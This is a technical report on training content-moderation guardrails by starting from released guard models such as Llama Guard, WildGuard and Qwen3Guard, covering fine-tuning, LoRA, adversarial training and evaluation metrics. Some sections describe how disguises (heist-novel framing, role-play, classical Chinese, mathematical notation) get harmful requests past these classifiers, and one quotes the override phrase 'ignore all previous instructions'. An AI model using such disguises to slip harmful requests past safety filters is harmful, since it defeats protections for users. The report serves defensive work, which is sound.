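# Pretrained safety guard models as starting points for training guardrails

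## What a guard model is and what it means to start training from one

A guard model is a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe and released for others to use. It runs alongside a second language model, usually a chat assistant, and checks users' messages, the assistant's replies, or both. Meta published an early example, Llama Guard, in December 2023. Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI have since released their own.

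A company that runs an assistant may need a filter that none of these developers has released. Its rules may forbid things that the released models allow, or its users may write in ways the developers never saw. The company then trains its own filter, which this report calls the guardrail. It can start from a guard model or from a general model, which is a pretrained or instruction-tuned language model that wasn't specifically trained as a safety classifier. The starting checkpoint is the set of weights the company loads before the first training step.

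Starting from a guard model was hardly an option before 2023. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani et al., 2023) lists several problems with using older moderation services, such as Google's Perspective API, as guardrails. The services did not distinguish between risks from the user and risks from the assistant. Each enforced one fixed policy and ran on a small model, which customers could not fine-tune because they had only API access. Meta released Llama Guard's weights and invited others to train it further.

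### Where the filter sits

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a setup that sends the user's prompt to the assistant and the guard model at the same time. The surrounding software uses the guard model's label to decide whether to interrupt the conversation. If the conversation continues, the guard model checks each token (a word or piece of a word) of the reply as the assistant produces it. Most open guard models check only finished replies, so a user watching the text appear can read harmful content before the guard model has labeled it.

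Checking the prompt and checking the reply are separate tasks. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) writes prompt classification as $p(Y \mid X)$ and response classification as $p(Y \mid X, R)$, where $X$ is the user's text, $R$ the reply and $Y$ the label. The standards also differ. Under the policy in *ShieldGemma* (Google, 2024), a prompt breaks the rules if it contains harmful content or tries to obtain it. A reply breaks them only if it contains such content itself, with the user's message used as context.

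The two labels can therefore differ within a single exchange. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo, so the prompt is safe but the response is unsafe. If a user asks for bomb instructions and the assistant refuses, the prompt is unsafe but the response is safe. Some categories apply only to prompts or only to responses. For example, Qwen3Guard uses its "jailbreak" label, which covers attempts to override the assistant's instructions, only for prompts.

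Operators also differ in how strict they want the prompt check to be. Some let a borderline prompt through and rely on the assistant to answer it safely, while others block it. The Qwen team suspects that this is why labels differ more across public datasets for prompts than for responses. Anyone who starts training from a guard model inherits its developers' choice of how strictly to check prompts.

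### One request through the filter

Suppose a user of a home-repair assistant types: "My neighbour is away until Sunday. Which window latches open from outside without leaving a mark?"

The software around the guard model places this message inside a longer text that contains the taxonomy (the list of harm categories with their definitions), the conversation, the required output format, and an instruction to assess the user's message. For example, the taxonomy might define criminal planning as statements that could help someone carry out a theft. Because the taxonomy is part of the input, an operator can edit it without retraining the model, though the model may follow an unfamiliar definition less reliably than one from its training data.

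The model then computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Two of them matter here, "safe" and "unsafe". These are the verdict tokens, and the guardrail turns their logits into a probability by ignoring the rest of the vocabulary:

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

If the logits were 2.1 for "unsafe" and 0.6 for "safe", the probability of "unsafe" would be 0.82. An operator with a threshold of 0.5 would block the message, and one with a threshold of 0.9 would let it pass. If Llama Guard's verdict is "unsafe", it then generates a second line that names the violated category.

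ShieldGemma works the same way, with "Yes" and "No" as verdict tokens and one harm type per query. The ShieldGemma team criticised guard models that return only a label, because operators need a probability to adjust the threshold. The probability is useful only if it carries information. Liu and colleagues found that nine guard models were poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence did not match how often they were right. For Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard (the Allen Institute's guard model), most predictions on one test set had a confidence above 90%. When scores cluster near 0 and 1, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 changes few verdicts.

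### Fine-tuning, LoRA and adversarial training

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on new examples. The home-repair company might label 5,000 of its users' messages and adjust the model's weights until its verdicts match the labels. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. Training starts at the checkpoint's weights $\Phi_0$ and ends at $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

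$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

and training changes only $A$ and $B$ (a constant that scales the added term is left out here). For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, that means 131,072 trainable numbers in place of about 16.8 million, or 0.8%. Hu and colleagues set $B$ to zero at the start, so the first training step begins from exactly the checkpoint's behaviour. If the checkpoint is a guard model, its weights stay in the sum throughout, and removing the adapter brings the old guard model back unchanged. Its behaviour has no such protection while the adapter is attached, because $BAx$ can cancel whatever $W_0x$ contributes.

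Adversarial training is fine-tuning on inputs altered to make the current classifier err, each paired with its true label. Suppose the guardrail catches the question about latches but passes it once an attacking program rewrites it as a scene in a heist novel. The trainer adds the rewritten version to the data, labelled unsafe. The trainer should also add a harmless question, such as one about draughty windows, rewritten as the same kind of scene and labelled safe. Otherwise the guardrail may learn to flag heist scenes in general. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) disguises both harmful and harmless prompts for this reason. Its first round starts from Qwen3Guard, and each later round starts from the previous round's weights.

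A project can also start from a checkpoint it trained itself. *WARD* (2026) describes a guard for web agents (assistants that browse on a user's behalf) that is meant to catch hostile instructions planted in web pages. Its adversarial stage starts from a checkpoint the project had trained earlier.

### What the starting checkpoint changes

For a binary verdict the usual training objective is the cross-entropy loss. Write $y = 1$ for an unsafe example and $y = 0$ for a safe one, and let $p_\theta(x)$ be the probability of "unsafe" that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to input $x$. Then

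$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \log p_\theta(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-p_\theta(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

The starting weights $\theta_0$ do not appear in this expression. If a guard model and the general model it was built from are trained on the same labelled data, both runs minimise the same function and differ only in their starting weights.

The latch question is labelled unsafe. The guard model gives that label a probability of 0.82, for a loss of $-\log 0.82 \approx 0.20$. A general model that gives it 0.40 has a loss of 0.92. The gradient with respect to the gap between the two logits is $p - y$, so its magnitude at the first update is 0.18 for the guard model and 0.60 for the general model. A real general model may start out worse than this. When Inan and colleagues prompted Llama 2 7B, the general model that Llama Guard was built on, to classify without any fine-tuning,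 it produced malformed output instead of verdicts.

The two runs can produce different models even if they use the same loss function. Training stops after a limited number of steps, and a large network has many weight settings that fit the training examples about equally well but behave differently on other inputs. The starting point influences which of these settings a run reaches.

The simple statement also needs two qualifications. With LoRA, $W_0$ is frozen and training can only reach weights of the form $W_0 + BA$, so a different checkpoint gives a different set of reachable weights. In adversarial training, the checkpoint also affects the data. Qi and colleagues apply the cross-entropy loss to each original prompt and to a disguised version of it, which they choose by attacking the current guardrail. Starting checkpoints with different weaknesses would therefore produce different training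 sets.

### Other ways to reuse a guard model

This report covers loading a guard model's weights and training them further, with either full fine-tuning or LoRA. Two other uses look similar but carry over different things from the guard model.

One option is to keep the guard model frozen and use it as a feature extractor. The company runs each message through it, takes the hidden state (the vector of numbers that the last layer produces), and trains a small new classifier on those vectors. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard has similar classifiers on its final layer, but it builds on general Qwen3 models rather than an existing guard model. This method takes little compute, but it can't change what the vectors contain. If the guard model maps the heist scene and an innocent scene to nearly the same vector, no classifier trained on those vectors will separate them well.

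A guard model can also act as a teacher, supplying labels or training signals for another model. To train the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, the Qwen team needed to know at which token a reply turns harmful. They cut replies off after each token, had several language models continue them, and ran the continuations through the finished Qwen3Guard. They marked a token as the turning point if at least 85% of the continuations were rated unsafe or controversial and a second model agreed. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) also uses a frozen teacher for its guardrail, LR-GUARD, which is built from a general model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with LoRA adapters added. A student like this can learn the teacher's judgements, including its mistakes, but it starts from a general model, so its results don't show how well starting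 from a guard model works.

### Robustness and generalisation

A guardrail can fail on a request because of how someone wrote it or because of what it asks for. *Robustness* here means that the guardrail still flags a harm covered in training when the request is disguised, for example as role-play, in code or in an unusual dialect. *Generalisation* means accuracy on harms, policies, datasets and input formats that the training did not cover.

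*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports both kinds of failure in a guardrail that the security company Sangfor ran in production from April to June 2026. The study selected six of the threats that the guardrail missed. Three were disguises: rewriting in classical Chinese, role-play framing and mathematical notation. The other three were subjects the guardrail had never learned to treat as harmful, including help with gambling.

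Testing on a different dataset is enough to reveal weak generalisation. The LR-GUARD study trained the same design separately on each of three public safety datasets and tested each version on all three. The scores are F1, which has a maximum of 100 and falls when the filter misses harmful prompts or flags harmless ones.

| Trained on | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
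|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Each version does best on its own dataset and scores about 4 to 20 points lower on the others. Some of that drop is probably because the datasets define harmful content differently, which no classifier could correct for without knowing the new dataset's policy.

Young (2025), *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, reports a much larger drop. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. It is hard to tell which weakness explains the drop. Most of the new prompts disguise the request by putting it in a business or research setting, but some count as harmful only under a broad definition, such as a printed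 example that just asks a company how to get into its vendor database. Nearly all of the 145 are also labeled harmful, whereas the public set includes many harmless prompts. Young's test of formats is easier to interpret. Across seven wordings of the instruction, the accuracy of the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by one point.

A guard model has already learned its developers' policy when further training begins, and it often applies that policy with high confidence. Where the new policy agrees with the old one, most verdicts are right from the first step, and the new data can be used for the hard cases. Where they disagree, training must first undo what the model learned. If the guard model gives a forbidden request a 0.01 probability of being unsafe, the loss on that request starts at 4.6, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives it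 a probability of 0.5. Inan and colleagues raised the issue in 2023, asking whether their own fine-tuning on a different taxonomy was "helping, or hurting", and it helped on the one dataset they tried. Someone choosing a checkpoint today has other policies to meet and attackers who adapt, and needs to know whether a guard model's earlier safety training will help or hinder the next round.

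## How today's guard models are built

Most open guard models follow the procedure that Meta used for Llama Guard in 2023. The developers write a list of harm categories, label prompts and replies against it, and fine-tune a general model to output the label as text. Later teams mostly changed the data and the labels, although a few replaced the procedure itself. Anyone who continues training one of these models has to fit new examples to its existing input template and set of labels.

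### Llama Guard

Llama Guard's taxonomy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated or controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Criminal planning covers crimes such as theft or arson, but only when a statement fits none of the other five categories.

To build the dataset, Inan and colleagues took only the first user message from each of the conversations Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness. An internal Llama model wrote new replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team, a group of specialists in provoking unsafe behaviour, then labelled each prompt and each reply separately with a verdict and a category. This produced 13,997 labelled prompts with replies. Inan and colleagues used a random three quarters of these, about 10,500, for training and the rest for evaluation.

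About half of the prompts in Llama Guard's dataset are safe. The unsafe ones are spread unevenly across categories, with 3,915 on criminal planning, 166 on illegal weapons, and 89 on self-harm. Only about 67 of the self-harm prompts are used for training, so a company whose users often write about self-harm should test Llama Guard on this category before relying on its existing training.

Meta started from Llama 2 7B, the smallest of the three available sizes, to reduce the cost of running the filter. It trained the model for only 500 steps, about one pass over the data, on eight NVIDIA A100 GPUs with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$.

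Inan and colleagues altered the training examples to keep the model from ignoring the taxonomy in its input. If every example had listed the same six categories, the model could have learned the labels from the messages alone.

Take the question about window latches from the previous section, which falls under criminal planning. In one version of the example, the training script deletes some categories that the message does not violate, such as sexual content, and the label stays "unsafe". In another version, the script deletes criminal planning and changes the label to "safe". The message is the same in both versions, and only the policy text differs. If a model ignores the policy, it gives both versions the same probability $p$ of being unsafe, and its combined loss is

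$$-\log p - \log(1-p)$$

This loss is at least 1.39, its value at $p = 0.5$. A model whose verdict depends on the policy text can bring the loss close to zero.

The script also shuffles the category numbers. Llama Guard reports a violation with a code such as "O3", where the number is the category's position in the list. Criminal planning may be O3 in one example and O1 in the next, with the target output changed to match. This prevents the model from memorising a fixed code for each category.

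These alterations delete and reorder categories but never reword a definition, so a model could fit the training data by checking whether the heading "Criminal Planning" is present, without using the sentences underneath. One result suggests that the policy text has a limited effect. When Inan and colleagues replaced Llama Guard's categories with those of an OpenAI test set, the area under the precision-recall curve (maximum 1) rose only from 0.837 to 0.847. Descriptions with two to four examples per category raised it to 0.872, so a larger gain was possible.

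A company that trains Llama Guard further should keep the template and apply the same deletions and shuffling to its own data. If every new example has the same fixed list, the training does not reward the model for continuing to use that list. The company also can't preserve the old behaviour by mixing in Meta's original examples, because, as *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) notes, Meta did not release Llama Guard's training data. All of the fine-tuning data was in English. Meta's Llama licence also covers models derived from the weights.

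### WildGuard: disguised prompts and refusals

WildGuard was partly a response to a weakness in the Llama Guard models. Rao and colleagues found that existing open guard models did reasonably well on plainly worded harmful prompts but much worse on disguised ones, so they built WildGuardTrain, a training set with many disguised prompts.

The disguises came from two public collections of real chat logs. The team searched these for potentially harmful requests and had GPT-4 separate what each user wanted from the trick used to disguise it. They then rewrote other prompts, both harmful and harmless, using random combinations of two to seven of these tricks. The training items without a reply include 11,289 harmful disguised prompts and 11,411 harmless ones. Because the split is so even, treating the disguise itself as a sign of harm would do little to help a model classify these prompts.

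Removing the disguised prompts from training lowered F1 on the disguised part of WildGuard's own test set from 85.5 to 77.1. The team produced those test prompts with the same method as the training prompts, so the result shows that WildGuard learned to handle these kinds of disguise. It is little evidence of how well WildGuard would handle a held-out attack family, meaning a kind of disguise kept out of training.

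WildGuard also detects refusals. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (a running program), a helpful answer and a needless refusal are both harmless, so measuring how often an assistant refuses harmless requests requires a separate refusal label. WildGuardTrain, the training set, has 86,759 items, of which 37,976 pair a prompt with a reply. Many of its prompts appear once with a refusal and once with an answer.

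Most of the labels came from GPT-4, which labelled the synthetic replies. Human annotators checked a sample of 500 items and agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of the prompt labels and 95% of the refusal labels, but on only 82% of the labels for harmful replies. A company that trains the model further on replies may therefore be starting from judgements that its own reviewers would not share.

Rao and colleagues built WildGuard from Mistral-7B-v0.3. They tried several general models and found only small differences between them, which they took as a sign that the training data mattered most. WildGuard classifies each exchange in three ways: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. It doesn't name a harm category, so a company that needs one must teach the model a new output field. A company with labels only for prompts can leave the other fields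 out of the loss. The weights and data are public, with terms of use on the dataset, so a company can mix WildGuard's original examples with new ones.

### Qwen3Guard: a third verdict and more languages

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a much larger training set, with more than 1.19 million examples for the generative version. About 27% are in Chinese, 22% in English and 10% in Korean, the next most common language. The Qwen team translated material into 15 additional languages. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, so for most of them it presumably relies on what the underlying Qwen3 model learned before safety training.

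Some of the examples come in pairs with similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard model does not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. Models trained to be safe rarely write unsafe replies, so the team generated these with base models, which have not had that training. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, and the combined safety labels reached an F1 above 0.9 on a human-labelled set.

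Qwen3Guard's main change to the output is a third verdict, "controversial", for content that some applications would allow and others would block. Few examples had this label, so the team created more:

1. They split the training data into two halves.
2. On the first half they trained two models with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, which made one model strict and the other permissive.
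3. They ran both models on the second half and marked an example as controversial if the verdicts conflicted.
4. They repeated the process with the halves swapped.

The report contradicts itself about step 2. It says that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, but also that the strict model was the one trained with extra safe examples. Anyone who copies the method should check on a validation set whether extra safe examples make the model stricter or more permissive. After step 2, the team corrected noisy labels, using the larger Qwen3-32B as a teacher.

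An operator can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The choice has a large effect on F1. The 8-billion-parameter model scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on ToxicChat, but 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on the Aegis dataset.

Most companies have only safe and unsafe labels. Ordinary fine-tuning on these teaches the model to stop using "controversial", and the difference between the two modes disappears. If the company wants a strict guardrail, it can count both non-safe verdicts as correct for an unsafe example:

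$$L = -\log\big(p_{\text{unsafe}} + p_{\text{controversial}}\big)$$

This raises their combined probability without forcing every harmful example into the "unsafe" class. The company also has to parse the output, which includes a category and, for replies, a refusal label. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, extracts these fields by matching text patterns. If further training changed the output format, such a parser could break even if the verdicts were right.

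Qwen3Guard is a practical starting checkpoint because its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use and modification, and its three sizes (0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters) suit different budgets. Each size was built from a public, instruction-tuned Qwen3 model, so a company can train the guard model and the original Qwen3 model on the same data and compare them.

### Templates and policies in other guard models

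Google's ShieldGemma comes in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. It checks one harm type per query, so a guardrail with six categories needs six queries or a single broader definition. The training data needs a yes-or-no label for each category the company wants to check, not just an overall "unsafe" label. Each query takes little compute, however, because the output is a single token.

IBM's Granite Guardian, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 4, and NVIDIA's NemoGuard also learn to predict a verdict. Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters, while Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion and can also check images. NemoGuard, a forerunner of NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard, builds on Llama 3.1 8B and follows the method NVIDIA described with its Aegis 2.0 dataset.

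The template can affect what a guard model judges. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. They asked several guard models to judge only the reply, so the verdict should not have changed. But with the unsafe prompt, the share of replies flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 21 for Llama Guard 3. It rose by only 0.4 points for NemoGuard and did not rise for ShieldGemma, both of which have separate templates for prompts and replies. The models differ in other ways too, so the template may not explain the whole gap. A company that trains a reply filter can address the problem by pairing the same safe reply with both kinds of prompt in its training data.

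OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, relies much more on the policy in its input. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) describes it as a pair of open-weight reasoning models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, that classify content under a policy supplied by the operator. *CourtGuard* (2026), a study of how guardrails adapt to new policies, includes a policy written for the smaller model. Each category in the policy lists violating content, labeled 1, and allowed content, labeled 0. For instance, medical advice without a disclaimer is a violation, but general educational information is not.

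With such a model, rewriting the policy takes less work than training, so it is the better first step. If that fails, the model's size makes training harder, since even the smaller version has more than twice as many parameters as the largest Qwen3Guard. Fine-tuning on only 0 and 1 labels may also weaken its reasoning from the policy to the verdict. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the general models of the same sizes are covered by Apache 2.0 and a separate usage policy.

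According to *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the YuFeng-XGuard model gives its verdict in the first output token, so software can act on it immediately. The model then writes an explanation only if asked. Operators can change the risk definitions without retraining, and the model is available in a full version and a lighter one. Because the verdict comes first, a company could in principle train the model on verdict labels alone, but it would then need to check that the explanations still match the verdicts.

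### Guards that reason before the verdict

A guard model can also write out its reasoning before giving its verdict. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built 127,544 training examples of this kind from four existing datasets. They gave GPT-4o each prompt, reply and label, and had it write the reasoning that leads to the label, with an average of 3.6 steps per example. Because GPT-4o saw the label in advance, a wrong label in the original data would lead it to write a plausible argument for the wrong verdict.

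In the first training stage, a general Llama model learns to reproduce the reasoning and the labels. In the second stage, the team samples several outputs from that model for each example and keeps the examples with both right and wrong verdicts. These are the hard examples, near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Other models trained on subsets of the data supply more of them.

The second stage then applies direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model to favour one output over another. Let $o^+$ be an output with the correct verdict, $o^-$ one with a wrong verdict, and $x$ the input. The loss for one pair is

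$$L = -\alpha \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{P_\theta(o^+ \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(o^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(o^- \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(o^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the model in training, $P_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the reference. The loss falls as the correct output becomes more likely relative to the wrong one, compared with the reference model. The weight $\alpha$ is above 1 when most sampled outputs were wrong and below 1 when most were right, so training concentrates on the harder examples.

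If the company continues training GuardReasoner on verdicts alone, the model learns to skip the reasoning. The company therefore first needs a stronger model to write reasoning for its own examples. Each check at run time also takes longer, because GuardReasoner writes several reasoning steps before its verdict.

Reasoning complicates the threshold as well. Llama Guard's probability of "unsafe" comes from one calculation, but in a reasoning guard it depends on which reasoning text $T$ the model happens to write:

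$$p(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \sum_T p(T \mid x)\, p(\text{unsafe} \mid x, T)$$

No one can add up every possible text, so an operator has to sample several or accept a score based on one. Liu, Gao and colleagues released their data, code and models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, so a company can repeat their first stage with its own examples added. The models derive from Llama 3.1 and 3.2, so Meta's licences apply to them too.

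### Small encoder classifiers

All the guard models described so far generate text, which takes a lot of computation just to choose between a few labels. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an encoder, a model that processes the whole input at once and generates no text. GLiGuard starts from DeBERTa-v3-base, a general encoder from Microsoft, and has only 0.3 billion parameters.

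The model's input lists the tasks and their possible labels, with a special marker before each label, followed by the text to check. The encoder turns the whole sequence into vectors, and a small network converts the vector at each marker into a score for that label. One pass therefore gives the safety verdict, the refusal label, and scores for 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies. By default, the verdict becomes "unsafe" if the model predicts any harm category, even if the main safety label was "safe".

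GLiGuard's main training labels came from WildGuardTrain, and its harm categories and jailbreak strategies came from GPT-4.1. As with Llama Guard, the training script varied the label list. It shuffled the labels at every step, left out each label with 15% probability, and removed whole tasks with 5% probability.

On one A100 GPU, GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds for a short text, compared with 426 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. The size of this gap is doubtful because something other than model size seems to have limited the test. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was no faster than the 8-billion one, and its throughput stayed at about 2.3 texts per second however many texts it received at once. Software designed for serving large models would probably narrow the gap, but GLiGuard is a small encoder and should still need much less compute.

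GLiGuard also takes little compute to train. The published settings use batches of eight examples for 20 passes over the data, and the model is small enough to update every weight without much memory. The labels are entries in a list, so the company doesn't have to worry about malformed output. But a training script for Llama Guard will need changes, and someone must map the company's categories to GLiGuard's label format. The developers also haven't tested the model broadly on other taxonomies, so a new category will probably need training examples as well as a new name in the input.

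Zaratiana and colleagues report that GLiGuard sometimes misses harmful requests inside long fictional stories. It also flags harmless requests that begin with a phrase like "ignore all previous instructions".

### Scoring by masked diffusion

Lek and colleagues' LLaDA-Guard measures whether a text is easier to predict under the label "safe" or the label "unsafe", whereas guard models usually predict the label from the text. It uses a masked diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides.

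To check the question about latches, the software adds the label "unsafe" to the input, hides about 15% of the question's tokens, and records how much probability the model gives to the true ones. It repeats this with the label "safe" and subtracts. Let $x_M$ be the text under judgement and $c$ any context that stays visible, such as the prompt when the model judges a reply. The score is

$$s = \log p_\theta(x_M \mid c, \text{unsafe}) - \log p_\theta(x_M \mid c, \text{safe})$$

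The model can't compute these two terms exactly, so the software estimates each from three random choices of hidden tokens. If the estimates were −60.0 for "unsafe" and −61.5 for "safe", the score would be 1.5. If both labels are equally common, the probability that the question is unsafe would then be 0.82.

One part of the training loss pushes the score towards the correct label, and another rewards the model for predicting the text well under that label. Every hidden token contributes to the loss, whereas an ordinary guard model learns only from the verdict. Lek and colleagues argue that this discourages shortcuts, such as flagging any message that mentions credit card details.

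They tested the idea by prompting the same trained model for a direct verdict, which gave worse results on every dataset in the comparison. But that model had been trained to score text by reconstruction, so a fairer test would train a second copy of the same base model to predict verdicts and compare the two.

Lek and colleagues added LoRA adapters to LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a general model, and trained them on 40,000 examples. Training took only 6 hours and 45 minutes on a single H100 GPU. Running the filter takes more compute than generating a verdict token, because it makes three estimates for each of two labels, which requires six passes over the text instead of one. The passes can run in parallel, but that doesn't reduce the total computation.

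Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard learned to predict text from left to right, so a company can't apply this method to their checkpoints just by changing the loss. The company only needs to label its own data as safe or unsafe. However, the score compares only those two labels, and Lek and colleagues did not test customised policies, so a company that changes its policy will probably need to train the model further.

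### Shared training data

| Guard model | Starting model and size | Training data | Taxonomy | Output | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Llama 2, 7B | About 10,500 of 13,997 labelled exchanges | 6 categories | Verdict and category codes | Weights |
| WildGuard | Mistral v0.3, 7B | 86,759 items | 13 categories, not in the output | Prompt harm, reply harm, refusal | Weights and data |
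| Qwen3Guard (generative) | Qwen3, 0.6B, 4B and 8B | Over 1.19 million examples | 9 categories | Three-level verdict, category, refusal | Weights, Apache 2.0 |
| GuardReasoner | Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B; Llama 3.1, 8B | 127,544 examples with reasoning | No fixed list | Reasoning, then prompt harm, reply harm, refusal | Weights, data and code |
| GLiGuard | DeBERTa-v3-base; 0.3B in total | WildGuardTrain with added labels | 14 harm categories, 11 jailbreak strategies | A score for each label | Weights and code |
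| LLaDA-Guard | LLaDA, 8B | 40,000 examples from WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0 | Safe or unsafe only | Difference between two text scores | Public base model and datasets |

Four of these six models were trained on WildGuardTrain, the training part of WildGuardMix. It supplies all of GLiGuard's training texts, 68% of GuardReasoner's examples and 29% of LLaDA-Guard's. Many of its labels came from GPT-4, although Zaratiana and colleagues call them human-annotated. The same labelling mistakes may therefore recur in guard models that look unrelated.

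The overlap also affects further training. If a company fine-tunes WildGuard, GuardReasoner or GLiGuard on WildGuardTrain, it repeats examples that the model was already trained on. The set would be new to a general model, and mostly new to LLaDA-Guard, which was trained on only about 14% of it. After such fine-tuning, a good score on WildGuard's test set would show that the guard model handles familiar kinds of prompts, but the company would still need other data to find out how the model handles messages from the company's own users.

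## How to measure a guardrail before and after training

Every score for a guardrail comes from four counts. A harmful prompt is a true positive (TP) if the guardrail flags it and a false negative (FN) if the guardrail misses it. A harmless prompt is a false positive (FP) if the guardrail flags it and a true negative (TN) if the guardrail lets it through. Some of the usual scores change with the share of harmful prompts in the test, even if the guardrail stays the same.

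### Precision, recall and the share of harmful prompts

Unsafe recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guardrail flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. F1 combines precision and recall and is low if either is low.

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

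$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Suppose the home-repair company tests a guardrail on 2,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful, and finds a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. The guardrail flags 95 of the 100 harmful prompts and 95 of the 1,900 harmless ones. Half of the prompts it flags are harmless, so its precision is 50% and its F1 is 0.66. Its accuracy, the share of all prompts that it labels correctly, is 95%, but a filter that flags nothing has the same accuracy.

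If 1,000 of the 2,000 prompts were harmful, the same guardrail would flag 950 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones. Precision and F1 would both be 95%. In general, with a share $\pi$ of harmful prompts, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives an example from outside AI safety. A detector had an average precision of 0.955 on two collections in which at least 82% of the items were positive. On a third collection, with 10.5% positives, its precision was 0.183. The formula predicted 0.177.

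In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, the WildGuardMix version of LR-GUARD scored 88.87 on its own test set and 69.25 on ToxicChat, averaged over three training runs. The share of harmful prompts also explains this drop, the largest in the paper's cross-dataset scores. The formula gives that share from the other scores, which are available for one of the runs.

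| Test set | Harmful prompts (calculated) | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 86.6% | 6.1% | 91.7% | 89.1 |
| ToxicChat | 7% | 90.6% | 5.3% | 56.6% | 69.6 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 54% | 94.1% | 40.1% | 73.3% | 82.4 |

LR-GUARD catches a larger share of the harmful prompts on ToxicChat than on WildGuardMix, and flags a smaller share of the harmless ones. If 44% of ToxicChat's prompts were harmful, LR-GUARD's F1 there would be about 92. Its more serious failure is on Aegis 2.0, where it flags 40% of the harmless prompts. F1 only partly reflects this because more than half of the prompts in that test set are harmful.

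Other drops in F1 reflect weaker detection. The version trained on ToxicChat catches 85.4% of the harmful prompts in ToxicChat but only 62.6% of those in WildGuardMix, with a false positive rate below 7% on both.

### Comparing checkpoints at the same false positive rate

Recall and the false positive rate both depend on the threshold. Suppose that, at a threshold of 0.5, a guard model has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2% before further training, and 90% and 8% after it. F1 on the company's 2,000 prompts has fallen from 0.73 to 0.53, even though recall has risen.

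Neither change shows whether training helped. The company could have lowered the old model's threshold until it also flagged 8% of harmless prompts. If its recall then reached 92%, the training made the filter worse. If it reached only 84%, the training improved it by six points. The comparison needs the same false positive rate for both models:

1. Choose a budget, such as 1% of harmless messages.
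2. Run the old checkpoint on a sample of harmless messages from real users, and set its threshold so that it flags 1% of them.
3. Set a separate threshold for the new checkpoint in the same way.
4. Measure recall on harmful prompts, and check the false positive rate on harmless messages that played no part in setting the thresholds.

The sample of harmless messages has to be large enough for the false-alarm budget. With 200 messages, a 1% budget allows two false alarms, so a single unusual message can move the threshold a long way. With 2,000 messages, it allows 20, but the true rate could still be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.4% because of sampling error.

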